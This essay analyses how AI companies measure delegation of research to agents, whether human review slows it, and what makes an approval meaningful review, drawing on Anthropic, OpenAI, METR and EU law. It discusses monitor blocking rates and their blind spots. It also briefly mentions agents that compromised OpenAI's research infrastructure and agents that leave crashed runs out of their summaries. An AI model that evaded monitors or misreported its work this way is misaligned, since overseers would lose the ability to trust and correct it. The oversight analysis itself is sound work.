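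The study also included no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew how far the effect applies to complex work.

Their point about the valve is persuasive, and it limits how much the nuclear study applies here. A reviewer is there to catch the agent's own errors, so the relevant failure is a failure of the assistant. But the meta-analysis is not a close match either, because its breakdowns were complete and obvious, and people had to take over by hand. A reviewer more often faces work that looks finished but contains a fault. Some of the experiments recorded whether people followed bad advice, but the meta-analysis included those results in its measure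 of awareness.

A company that capped its agents' level of automation to protect the quality of review would be relying on a relationship that researchers found mainly among students doing other tasks. It could learn more by testing its own reviewers.

### Faults that a threshold must avoid

Designers can tolerate many of these problems because they can choose a level and then test the system with real operators. The problems are more serious for a threshold, because a company has to act when the number crosses it, regardless of what the number leaves out. Four of them would matter most, and measuring what people actually do would fix some of those four more fully than others.

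A single level of automation can't describe a company whose agents need approval to launch a run but choose freely what to report. Measuring behaviour helps because each change can be counted separately, but publishing only a total would again obscure the differences between tasks. Suppose people properly review 891 of 900 code changes and 40 of 100 changes to safety tests. The overall share is 93%, even though most changes to the safety tests went through without proper review. To show this, the company would have to report each kind of work separately, and a threshold would have to apply to each.

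A level of automation records what a reviewer is supposed to do, so it stays the same even if the reviewer stops doing it. Direct measurement avoids this fault if the evidence comes from records of actual reviews or from tests of reviewers. A figure that the company derives from its written approval rules has the same fault, because those rules also describe only what reviewers are supposed to do.

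**A rank shows who approves changes but not how well they review them.** Counting approvals would not fix this. The count gives nominal coverage, the share of material changes that a person has formally approved, which could be 100% even if nobody read the changes. The measure must also include the detection rate, the share of serious faults in reviewed changes that reviewers find and stop. This is much harder to observe, because approval records don't show faults that everyone missed.

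**The steps are unequal, so levels cannot be averaged.** On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from 5 to 6 removes the need for approval, while the step from 8 to 9 changes only what the computer reports. Suppose half of a company's launches are at level 4, where the computer only suggests an action, and half are at level 6, where it acts unless someone vetoes in time. The average is 5, the level at which every launch needs a person's approval, yet half of these launches go ahead if nobody answers. The meta-analysis used rankings partly for this reason. It found no sound way to rank a system that does a lot of the analysis against one that does a little of the deciding.

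Unlike levels, shares can be combined across teams. If people properly review 40 of one team's 50 changes and 10 of another team's 50, they have reviewed half of the hundred. But a simple count gives a small edit to a test the same weight as a new training recipe, so the company still has to decide which changes are material and whether some should count more than others.

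## How much AI research have companies delegated, and does human review still slow it down?

A company needs a list of its research tasks before it can report what share of the research is done by AI. Economists who study automation usually take such lists from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why that database is too coarse for AI companies. The first task listed under "Computer and Information Research Scientists", the closest occupation, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

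Epoch AI drew up its own list of over sixty tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It gave more detail on tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about this kind of work. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it.

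| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1: marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| 3: collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4: leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve outputs |
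| 5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Only the level 2 definition has a person reviewing everything. The level 3 definition mentions direction and decisions but not review. At level 4 the person approves outputs, which could take much less work than reading them.

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and expects the list to need revision. AI systems might not need some tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, if they can share information in other ways. New tasks may appear, and a future system might make progress by methods so unlike today's research that the list would miss them.

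### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied this scale to its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much of the research AI does, how well companies oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic sampled tasks from its research and development, weighted them to estimate shares of the total work, and had Claude do most of the rating.

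In August 2026, AI led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous. That leaves roughly two-thirds or a little more at "AI collaborates", where people still make the decisions.

The share of research that AI leads depends a good deal on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a sample contains 90 debugging tasks and ten decisions about which training runs to scale up, and AI leads 26 of the debugging tasks and none of the decisions. AI then leads 26% of the work if every task counts equally, but only 14% if each decision counts as much as nine debugging tasks. Neither weighting is wrong, but separate figures for the two kinds of task would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether people still control the direction of research.

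Having Claude rate the work is practical because no team of people could read so many records, but it means that Claude is judging how much of the work Claude did. Even an impartial rater who relied on these records would overstate the AI's part, because they contain everything the agent wrote but leave out the time a researcher spent thinking about the problem or arguing over it with a colleague. Anthropic could estimate the error by asking the people who did the work to rate a random subset of it without seeing Claude's ratings.

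The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for rating errors alone to explain, but its size depends partly on where the boundary between two levels lies. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the models could have raised a quarter of the work to that level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to delegate as the first quarter, but some of them may be decisions that people intend to keep making themselves.

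### Thirty thousand agents and few blocked actions

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents run on its systems at the same time, and that its automated monitors rarely block anything they do. People can't closely supervise that many agents. Even if 3,000 people shared the job, each would have to follow ten agents at once, all working faster than a person can read.

A low blocking rate could mean that agents seldom try anything harmful or that the monitors seldom notice. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day and the monitors block 100 of them, a blocking rate of 0.01%. Staff review the blocked actions and find that 80 were harmful and 20 were false alarms. If the monitors catch 80% of harmful actions, the agents attempted 100 that day and 20 got through. If the monitors catch only 5%, the same blocking rate means that the agents attempted 1,600 and 1,520 got through.

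To tell these cases apart, the company has to know what share of harmful actions its monitors catch, which it could measure with seeded faults (errors that testers insert on purpose). Even without that measurement, the blocking rate shows that the monitors hardly interrupt the agents' work, and it sets an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

Some faults also consist entirely of harmless actions. An agent that leaves crashed runs out of a summary has only opened files and written text, so a monitor looking for dangerous commands would not stop it. Since the monitors are automated, their blocking rate doesn't measure whether a person ever looked at the work.

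In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists wider monitoring coverage among the changes the company then made. A blocking rate from before that change would have left out anything the monitors did not yet cover.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

According to OpenAI's figures, until June 2026 its research staff worked more hours in total than their agents ran. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or nearly 25 hours per person each day. A researcher who set aside two hours a day to check it all would have under five minutes for each hour of agent work.

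AI use varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. If those heavy users also delegate the most, much of OpenAI's agent work may depend on the attention of a small group.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories, but counted tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. It has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring runs, while high-level planning is still a very small fraction. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities. But a token count would show little planning even if agents did a lot of it, because a one-sentence decision to scale up a run uses far fewer tokens than the thousands of lines of code for that run.

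Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens came from Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, and the remaining 0.2% from ChatGPT. At outside organisations, Codex's share was 63%. The figures show that OpenAI employees have almost stopped using the chatbot in favour of the agent, but they don't measure how much of their work employees have delegated, because they exclude work done without either tool.

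OpenAI's most useful measure of human involvement is how often people intervened in agents' work. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

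This figure is better evidence of human involvement than a count of approvals, because someone who steps in must have noticed something. It also suggests that people were contributing to the results on long tasks, at least until the summer. It is weaker evidence that they were stopping faults, because a researcher might have intervened to correct a serious error or because they had changed their mind about what to test. The figure covers only successful tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, so it leaves out sessions in which an agent made an error that nobody noticed.

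OpenAI's researchers also seem to ask one another for help less often. Several teams have seen attendance drop at the office hours they held for colleagues with failing experiments, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have declined too. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it probably is. But researchers who brought failing experiments to office hours also showed them to someone outside the project, who might have spotted a fault unrelated to their question.

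### What "leads" implies about approval and understanding

None of these figures measures how well people understand the work they approve. Anthropic's "leads" comes closest, since its definition at least mentions approval.

When AI moves from "collaborates" to "leads", the researcher sees less of the work directly, as happens when they read a summary instead of the logs. A researcher collaborating with AI on a training recipe decides which examples to include and which runs to abandon. When AI leads, the agent may make two hundred such choices before anyone sees the recipe, and the researcher has to guess which ones to check.

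A task counts as "AI leads" whether a person spends a day rerunning the agent's comparison or approves the recipe between meetings, so the 26% does not measure the share of research that nobody checks. The other 74% was not necessarily reviewed carefully either, since at "collaborates" a person can direct an agent closely and still accept its code unread.

The boundary between "leads" and "autonomous" has a similar weakness. A task counts as autonomous when it involves little or no human effort. If a company keeps an approval step, it can argue that a person is still involved, even if that person approves everything within seconds. Anthropic's finding that none of its work is fully autonomous may therefore reflect its procedures as much as how closely its staff check the work, and the figure could stay at zero even as they checked less and less.

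### How much a human step can slow a cycle

Even careless approval takes some time, and so does everything else that people still do. Amdahl's law puts a number on how far this holds back the whole cycle. Let *h* be the share of the original cycle that people take, and let the rest become *k* times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

If a research cycle takes ten working days and people need one of them to choose the question and approve the result, *h* is 10%.

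| How much faster the other nine days become | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up | People's share of the new cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 days | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 1.9 days | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 1.09 days | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Without limit | 1 day | 10 times | 100% |

The cycle cannot speed up more than tenfold while people still need a day for their part, however fast the agents become. The last column matches what OpenAI expects within its own organisation, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

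The tenfold limit assumes that the human part of the cycle can't shrink. If managers cut that eight-hour day to one hour, the limit rises to eightyfold. When agents were slow, this cut would have saved less than a tenth of the cycle, and hardly anyone would have thought it worth the risk. With agents a hundred times faster, it would make the cycle about five times shorter. A company therefore gains more from cutting review time as its agents get faster.

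The law also describes a single cycle, but a company runs many at once. While one recipe waits for approval, agents can start on the next. The company's total output then depends less on how long each approval takes than on how many approvals its reviewers can complete in a week.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a company makes 2,000 material changes a week and a proper review of each takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 1,500 hours. If each reviewer can spare ten hours a week, the company needs 150 reviewers. If agents then raise its output eightfold to 16,000 changes a week, review takes 12,000 hours and the company needs 1,200 reviewers.

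The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, whose typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure probably also overstates the growth in material changes, because some of the extra code goes into exploratory tools and overdue cleanup that nobody would have got round to before, and much of that could not alter a model. If material changes only tripled, the company would still need 450 reviewers, 300 more than it had.

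A company that keeps its original 150 reviewers has to compromise in one of three ways. It could cut each review from 45 minutes to less than six, review one change in eight properly and let the rest through, or keep the old standard and let the queue grow by 14,000 changes a week. After a month, that queue would take 28 weeks to clear. Only the growing queue slows the research down, and it is the option that everyone in the company would notice and complain about.

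Queues also form well before reviewers run out of time, because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is the average length of a review multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. If reviews average 45 minutes, the average wait is three hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and over 14 hours at 95%. A team of reviewers sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but they would still climb steeply as spare time runs out.

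Waiting for human review doesn't delay research if the computing cluster would have been full anyway. OpenAI says computing power also limits its progress, and expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Delays in one place can also push work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power the following week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Required human approval could have a similar effect if it covers only some kinds of change, because researchers and agents could move to work that doesn't need it.

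### How fast is Anthropic moving?

If human review severely slowed AI research, a company that relies on that review should have trouble speeding up. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

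METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on roughly double for well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers,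 so it is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

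Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore can't see how much weight METR gave to review queues, or whether it expected Anthropic to get rid of them by reviewing less.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording made it sound lower. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Anthropic had become less confident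 in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements (Benzinga, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Employees report much larger gains than these. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such things accurately.

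Even if AI did make staff four times as productive, research would not progress four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power and agents cannot create more of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure itself, and calls it very unlikely that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff did everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast.

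A doubling of research speed shows that human review has not prevented a large acceleration at Anthropic, but research might have sped up even more without it. By Amdahl's law, a process can become twice as fast even if some steps have not sped up at all, as long as those steps took no more than half of the original cycle. The limit is 77% at METR's lower figure of 1.3, and a third at a speedup of 3. Review could therefore be seriously slowing Anthropic's research at any of these speedups.

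### Evidence that review is the bottleneck

Anthropic has described human code review as a bottleneck, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeats the claim, calling it a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Companies already have most of the records needed to test the claim. Their code systems log when an author requests a review and when a reviewer decides, and their clusters log what runs and when.

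| Record | What it would show if review is the bottleneck | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue time | Changes spend a large and growing share of their life waiting for a reviewer | Authors let unimportant changes sit |
| Idle agents and machines | Agents or reserved computing time stand unused until someone approves a change | Hardware faults, or nobody has given the agents more work |
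| Finished work in stock | Approved ideas are scarce while unapproved ones pile up | Agents produce many ideas that are not worth approving |

Queue time needs the most care to interpret. A long queue slows research only if the changes in it would otherwise have moved forward, so the company should look at those that had everything else they needed, including a place on the cluster. A queue can also be short because reviewers are rushing. The 150 reviewers in the earlier calculation could keep up with eight times as many changes by spending under six minutes on each, and the queue times would then show no bottleneck. To make sense of queue times, the company therefore also needs to record how long reviewers spend on each change.

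Rejected work helps show whether review stops bad changes as well as slowing research. If changes wait two days and reviewers then approve every one, review may only be adding delay. The reasons for rejections also need checking, since a reviewer can send back a change over a variable name. A low rejection rate does not prove that review is useless, because agents may produce better work when they or their users expect someone to read it.

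A trial would show more clearly than any of these records whether review slows research. A company could give some randomly chosen teams extra reviewers for a month while keeping the time per review steady. If those teams complete more experiments than the others, review was holding them back. If their review queues get shorter but they complete no more experiments, something else is limiting them, most likely computing power or the supply of ideas worth testing. A rougher test would be to compare output in weeks when many reviewers are on holiday with output in other weeks.

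Outsiders could soon be able to ask for this evidence. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor key metrics such as its index. Queue times and rejection rates would be easy to add to those metrics, and would reveal less to competitors than the training data that Anthropic wanted METR to leave out.

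## When does an approval count as meaningful review?

A company needs a rule for which approvals count before it can report what share of its changes people properly review. European courts have had to make a similar distinction, because EU law treats decisions that software makes alone differently from those in which a person plays a real part.

### Token involvement in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids companies to make important decisions about a person by automated processing alone, such as automatically refusing an online loan application. Under European regulators' guidance, a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve the software's decisions if the employee routinely applies them without influencing the result. A person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence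 to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had meaningfully reviewed decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had described the closures as final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. But Uber did not show that these investigations were much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and there were no examples or figures for cases in which staff talked to a driver before deciding whether to close the account for good. The court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The barrister Turner (2023)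 says this overturned the lower court's decision on the point.

An AI company could run into the same difficulty. A written procedure and a list of reviewers would show that people were assigned to review changes, but the company would need examples of changes they had stopped or altered to show that their review mattered.

Later that year the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If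 only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman might have had no way to get a full explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide one and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in the decision but nearly always followed the score. The court did not define how much reliance on the score is too much, or what an employee would have to do for their involvement to count.

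Careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate, so a high rate is weak evidence that reviewers are approving changes without checking them. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, ten of which contain a serious fault. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who rejects ten changes at random also approves 99%, but on average catches only 0.1 faults. A reviewer who reads nothing and approves everything has a rate of 100%.

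The European cases also began with a complaint. A driver who loses an account knows about it and can sue, but nobody outside an AI company would normally hear of a careless approval. Evidence of one would have to come from the company's records or from inspectors with access to them.

### What an overseer needs

The courts have mostly identified what falls short. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

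- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which someone exhausted may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

Someone whose stop button is broken, or whose objections everyone ignores by default, has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. They distinguish this from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line. A reviewer who could delay a large training run at great expense therefore has causal power, even if using it would rarely be wise.

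Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A person is effective if they meet the conditions well enough for the setting, but the paper doesn't specify how well that is.

The EU AI Act covers many of the same points in its rule on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

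Some of these requirements are much more precise than others. Sterz and colleagues point out that a stop button is concrete, but "properly understand" leaves much open to interpretation. They also note that the rule mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input. Bodkin and colleagues also find the required extent of understanding poorly specified.

Article 14 also governs design, so a provider can make oversight possible without anyone carrying it out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping would not meet the Act's standard of effective oversight. But the paper defines an overseer as someone who can step in without being a necessary link in every decision. Under that definition, Article 14 describes supervision rather than a human gate. Article 14 is useful for identifying what reviewers need, but it does not settle which approvals count as meaningful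 review.

### Oversight as cover

Some critics think that requirements for human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents in a 2022 paper. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the argument, evidence suggests that people are often poor at supervising AI systems, so requiring human oversight may mainly legitimise flawed systems. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people could oversee these systems before anyone relied on their oversight. It is also ironic that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human experts and then ask those experts to catch its mistakes.

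*Humanwashing* (2026) complains that AI developers often answer concerns by promising a human in the loop, and that too few people examine what that human actually does.

Green's worry applies to AI research. Suppose a company reports that people approved every material change last quarter, and a regulator lets the research continue on that basis. If the reviewers could not have found a serious fault, their approvals made the research look safer without making it safer. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because people did catch automated systems' errors in some studies, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before working out what it requires. Green's argument is strongest against rules that a company can satisfy by having a person present, and has less force against rules that require evidence of how well the reviewers perform, which is close to what Green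 proposed.

The reviewer may also suffer, by taking the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares human operators in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human.

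Suppose a flawed safety test misleads a company, and investigators find that an engineer approved the test along with 39 other changes that morning. The company can blame the engineer, but on Sterz and colleagues' account, the engineer is morally responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An inspector could check whether the company has created a moral crumple zone by comparing the people who answered for past failures with the people who could have prevented them.

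### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight becomes empty when a person's understanding falls below a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As AI takes over the reasoning in a task, people stop practising it. Nobody notices the loss while the results are good, but when something unusual goes wrong, the person in charge can't work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues call such a human in the loop a legal fiction that gives the institution someone to blame, much as Elish had warned.

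Someone above the threshold can find errors behind a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when work should stop. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Software developers must know what the code assumes, what has to stay true while it runs, and how it could fail, but they need not memorise syntax. A company could check this by asking them to walk through the code, diagnose a deliberately planted fault, or trace the causes of a past incident. They would have to work without AI, because otherwise the exercise might only measure how well the AI explains things.

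Lin and colleagues say these checks should be periodic but give no pass mark. They also report no experiment that locates the threshold or shows that oversight collapses suddenly rather than gradually getting worse. If the decline is gradual, a company could still set a minimum, but the number would depend on how much risk it was willing to accept. When people fall short, Lin and colleagues suggest redesigning the work, changing the reviewer's role or moving responsibility elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues object that this does not explain how to apply the principle at a leading AI company or make further work depend on it. They propose comprehension audits to address this.

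### Four conditions that an outsider could check

These sources support a working definition in which an approval counts as meaningful review if the reviewer has enough information, understanding and time to find a serious fault, and is free to stop the change by refusing approval.

Information and understanding are both parts of epistemic access, but they need different remedies. A company can give a reviewer missing logs in a minute, while missing expertise may take years to acquire. Time matters partly because a rushed reviewer can't use either. Freedom to refuse covers causal power and the pressures that might keep someone from using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires that reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to study it, and both the standing and the practical means to change what happens. It doesn't list understanding separately, but Lin and colleagues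 show that understanding is worth adding.

The definition leaves out fitting intentions because an outsider cannot inspect what a reviewer wants. A lazy or malicious reviewer could therefore meet all four conditions and still let faults through. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, which may be lower because of cost or negligence. The four conditions establish that a reviewer could have caught a fault. The company has to test separately for the detection rate, which is how often reviewers do catch faults.

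| Condition | Evidence an outsider could inspect | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The review page as the reviewer saw it, and logs of the files and results they opened | People open files without reading them |
| Understanding | The reviewer's unaided explanation of a recent change, or their diagnosis of a seeded fault | Reviewers might study for the test but not for ordinary reviews |
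| Time | How long the reviewer had the change open, and what else they approved in that time | Someone may leave a window open over lunch |
| Freedom to refuse | Whether the system blocks a refused change, and what happened after past refusals | Reviewers who expect to lose may never refuse |

To check what information reviewers had, an inspector could take twenty approved experiments, look for runs that the agents left out of their write-ups, and see whether the reviewers could have found them. The inspector should also confirm that the company used the version that was approved.

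Nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so there is a limit to how well researchers can understand a change. Bodkin and colleagues would expect them to understand thoroughly how the team designed the change and how its code behaves, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

The minimum time needed for a meaningful review depends on the change. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who spent as little as twenty seconds checking an AI targeting system's output before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Twenty seconds might be enough to check a corrected typo, but not a new training recipe. A company could ask experts to review a random sample of changes carefully, then compare their times with those of its ordinary reviewers.

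To test whether reviewers are free to refuse, an inspector could have one reject a harmless change and see whether it goes through anyway. The inspector could also compare how much work it takes to approve a change and to reject one. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave some outputs alone that they would otherwise have changed. They also warn about conflicting roles, which could affect a reviewer whose own project is waiting for the change. A quota of refusals would be a poor remedy, because reviewers might reject a sound fix to a safety test to meet it. That would add risk, and according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight also reduces the risks that human intervention introduces.

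An approval counts as meaningful review only if it meets all four conditions. If 90% of approvals meet each condition, the share that meets all four could be anywhere from 60%, if no approval fails more than one, to 90%, if the same approvals fail all four. If a company reported only the four separate figures, readers could not tell where in that range the share falls.

### Five hard cases

The training recipe described earlier is a good test case for the definition. Its data accidentally include questions the company uses to evaluate its models.

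A reviewer who reads only an AI summary would normally fail on information. If the summary mentions longer examples and better scores but not where the examples came from, the reviewer cannot discover the overlap. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing can still approve or reject a request, and asks what a summarised justification must contain to make the check more than a rubber stamp. One answer is that each claim should link to its evidence, and a reviewer who followed the links to the data could pass. People might disagree about whether a reviewer can rely on a summary from a separate model that has caught nearly every omission in past tests. Doing so could be reasonable, but the model would then be finding the faults, so the company should not count the approval as human review.

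Approving the recipe because all tests pass is no better, since the leaked questions would raise the scores. Lin and colleagues regard passing tests as a surface check that works until something unusual happens, and an agent may also have written the tests. The verdict is less clear when an agent rewrites code to run faster without changing its results, and people have already written thorough tests for those results. Approval based on those tests could count as meaningful review if the reviewer knows what they cover and what they would miss. Knowing only that the tests passed would not meet the requirement for understanding.

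A reviewer who approves fifty changes in an hour has 72 seconds for each, which is too little if they differ in substance. If a single button approves the whole batch, the reviewer is also less free to refuse, because stopping one bad change means blocking 49 sound ones. But if a script made the same edit in fifty files, the reviewer could study the script and treat the batch as one change. The company would need an automatic comparison of all fifty files to confirm that the edits match, because if one file differs, a random check of ten has only a one in five chance of including it.

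A reviewer who knows that a manager would overrule any objection isn't free to refuse, so their approval isn't meaningful review, however well they understand the change. They may also be blamed later for approving it. Still, someone in a company must have the last word, and the manager's decision can count as the meaningful review if the manager reads the objection, understands the evidence and takes the time to weigh it. People can reasonably disagree about how often managers can overrule reviewers before refusing becomes pointless. An inspector could start by checking whether a refusal has ever held up a change that a manager wanted.

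The hardest case is a reviewer who checks the design but not the code. Suppose the recipe's design calls for removing all test questions from the training data, but the agent's code removes only exact copies and leaves reworded ones in. The reviewer could meet all four conditions for judging the design and still miss this fault. This review falls short of Bodkin and colleagues' standard, which also requires someone responsible to understand how the code behaves. Defenders of design review can answer that a bad plan does more damage than a bug, and that people no longer have time to read everything agents write. The company could fairly count this as a review of the design alone. For the whole change to pass, someone would also have to check the filter, either by reading its code or by searching the finished data for reworded test questions.

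## Why do people check machines less carefully over time?

A reviewer who has the information, understanding, time and freedom needed for meaningful review may still catch fewer faults a year later. Psychologists have studied such declines since the 1940s, mostly in radar operators, pilots, baggage screeners and doctors. People's attention fades when they monitor something for a long time, and they overlook things they rarely see. They also come to rely on a machine that is usually right, and may lose skills they no longer use.

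### Attention fades during a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a hand move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to notice when it took a double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour, then fell more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. The problem was attention rather than eyesight, since shorter sessions, breaks, feedback and, temporarily, amphetamines all improved people's results.

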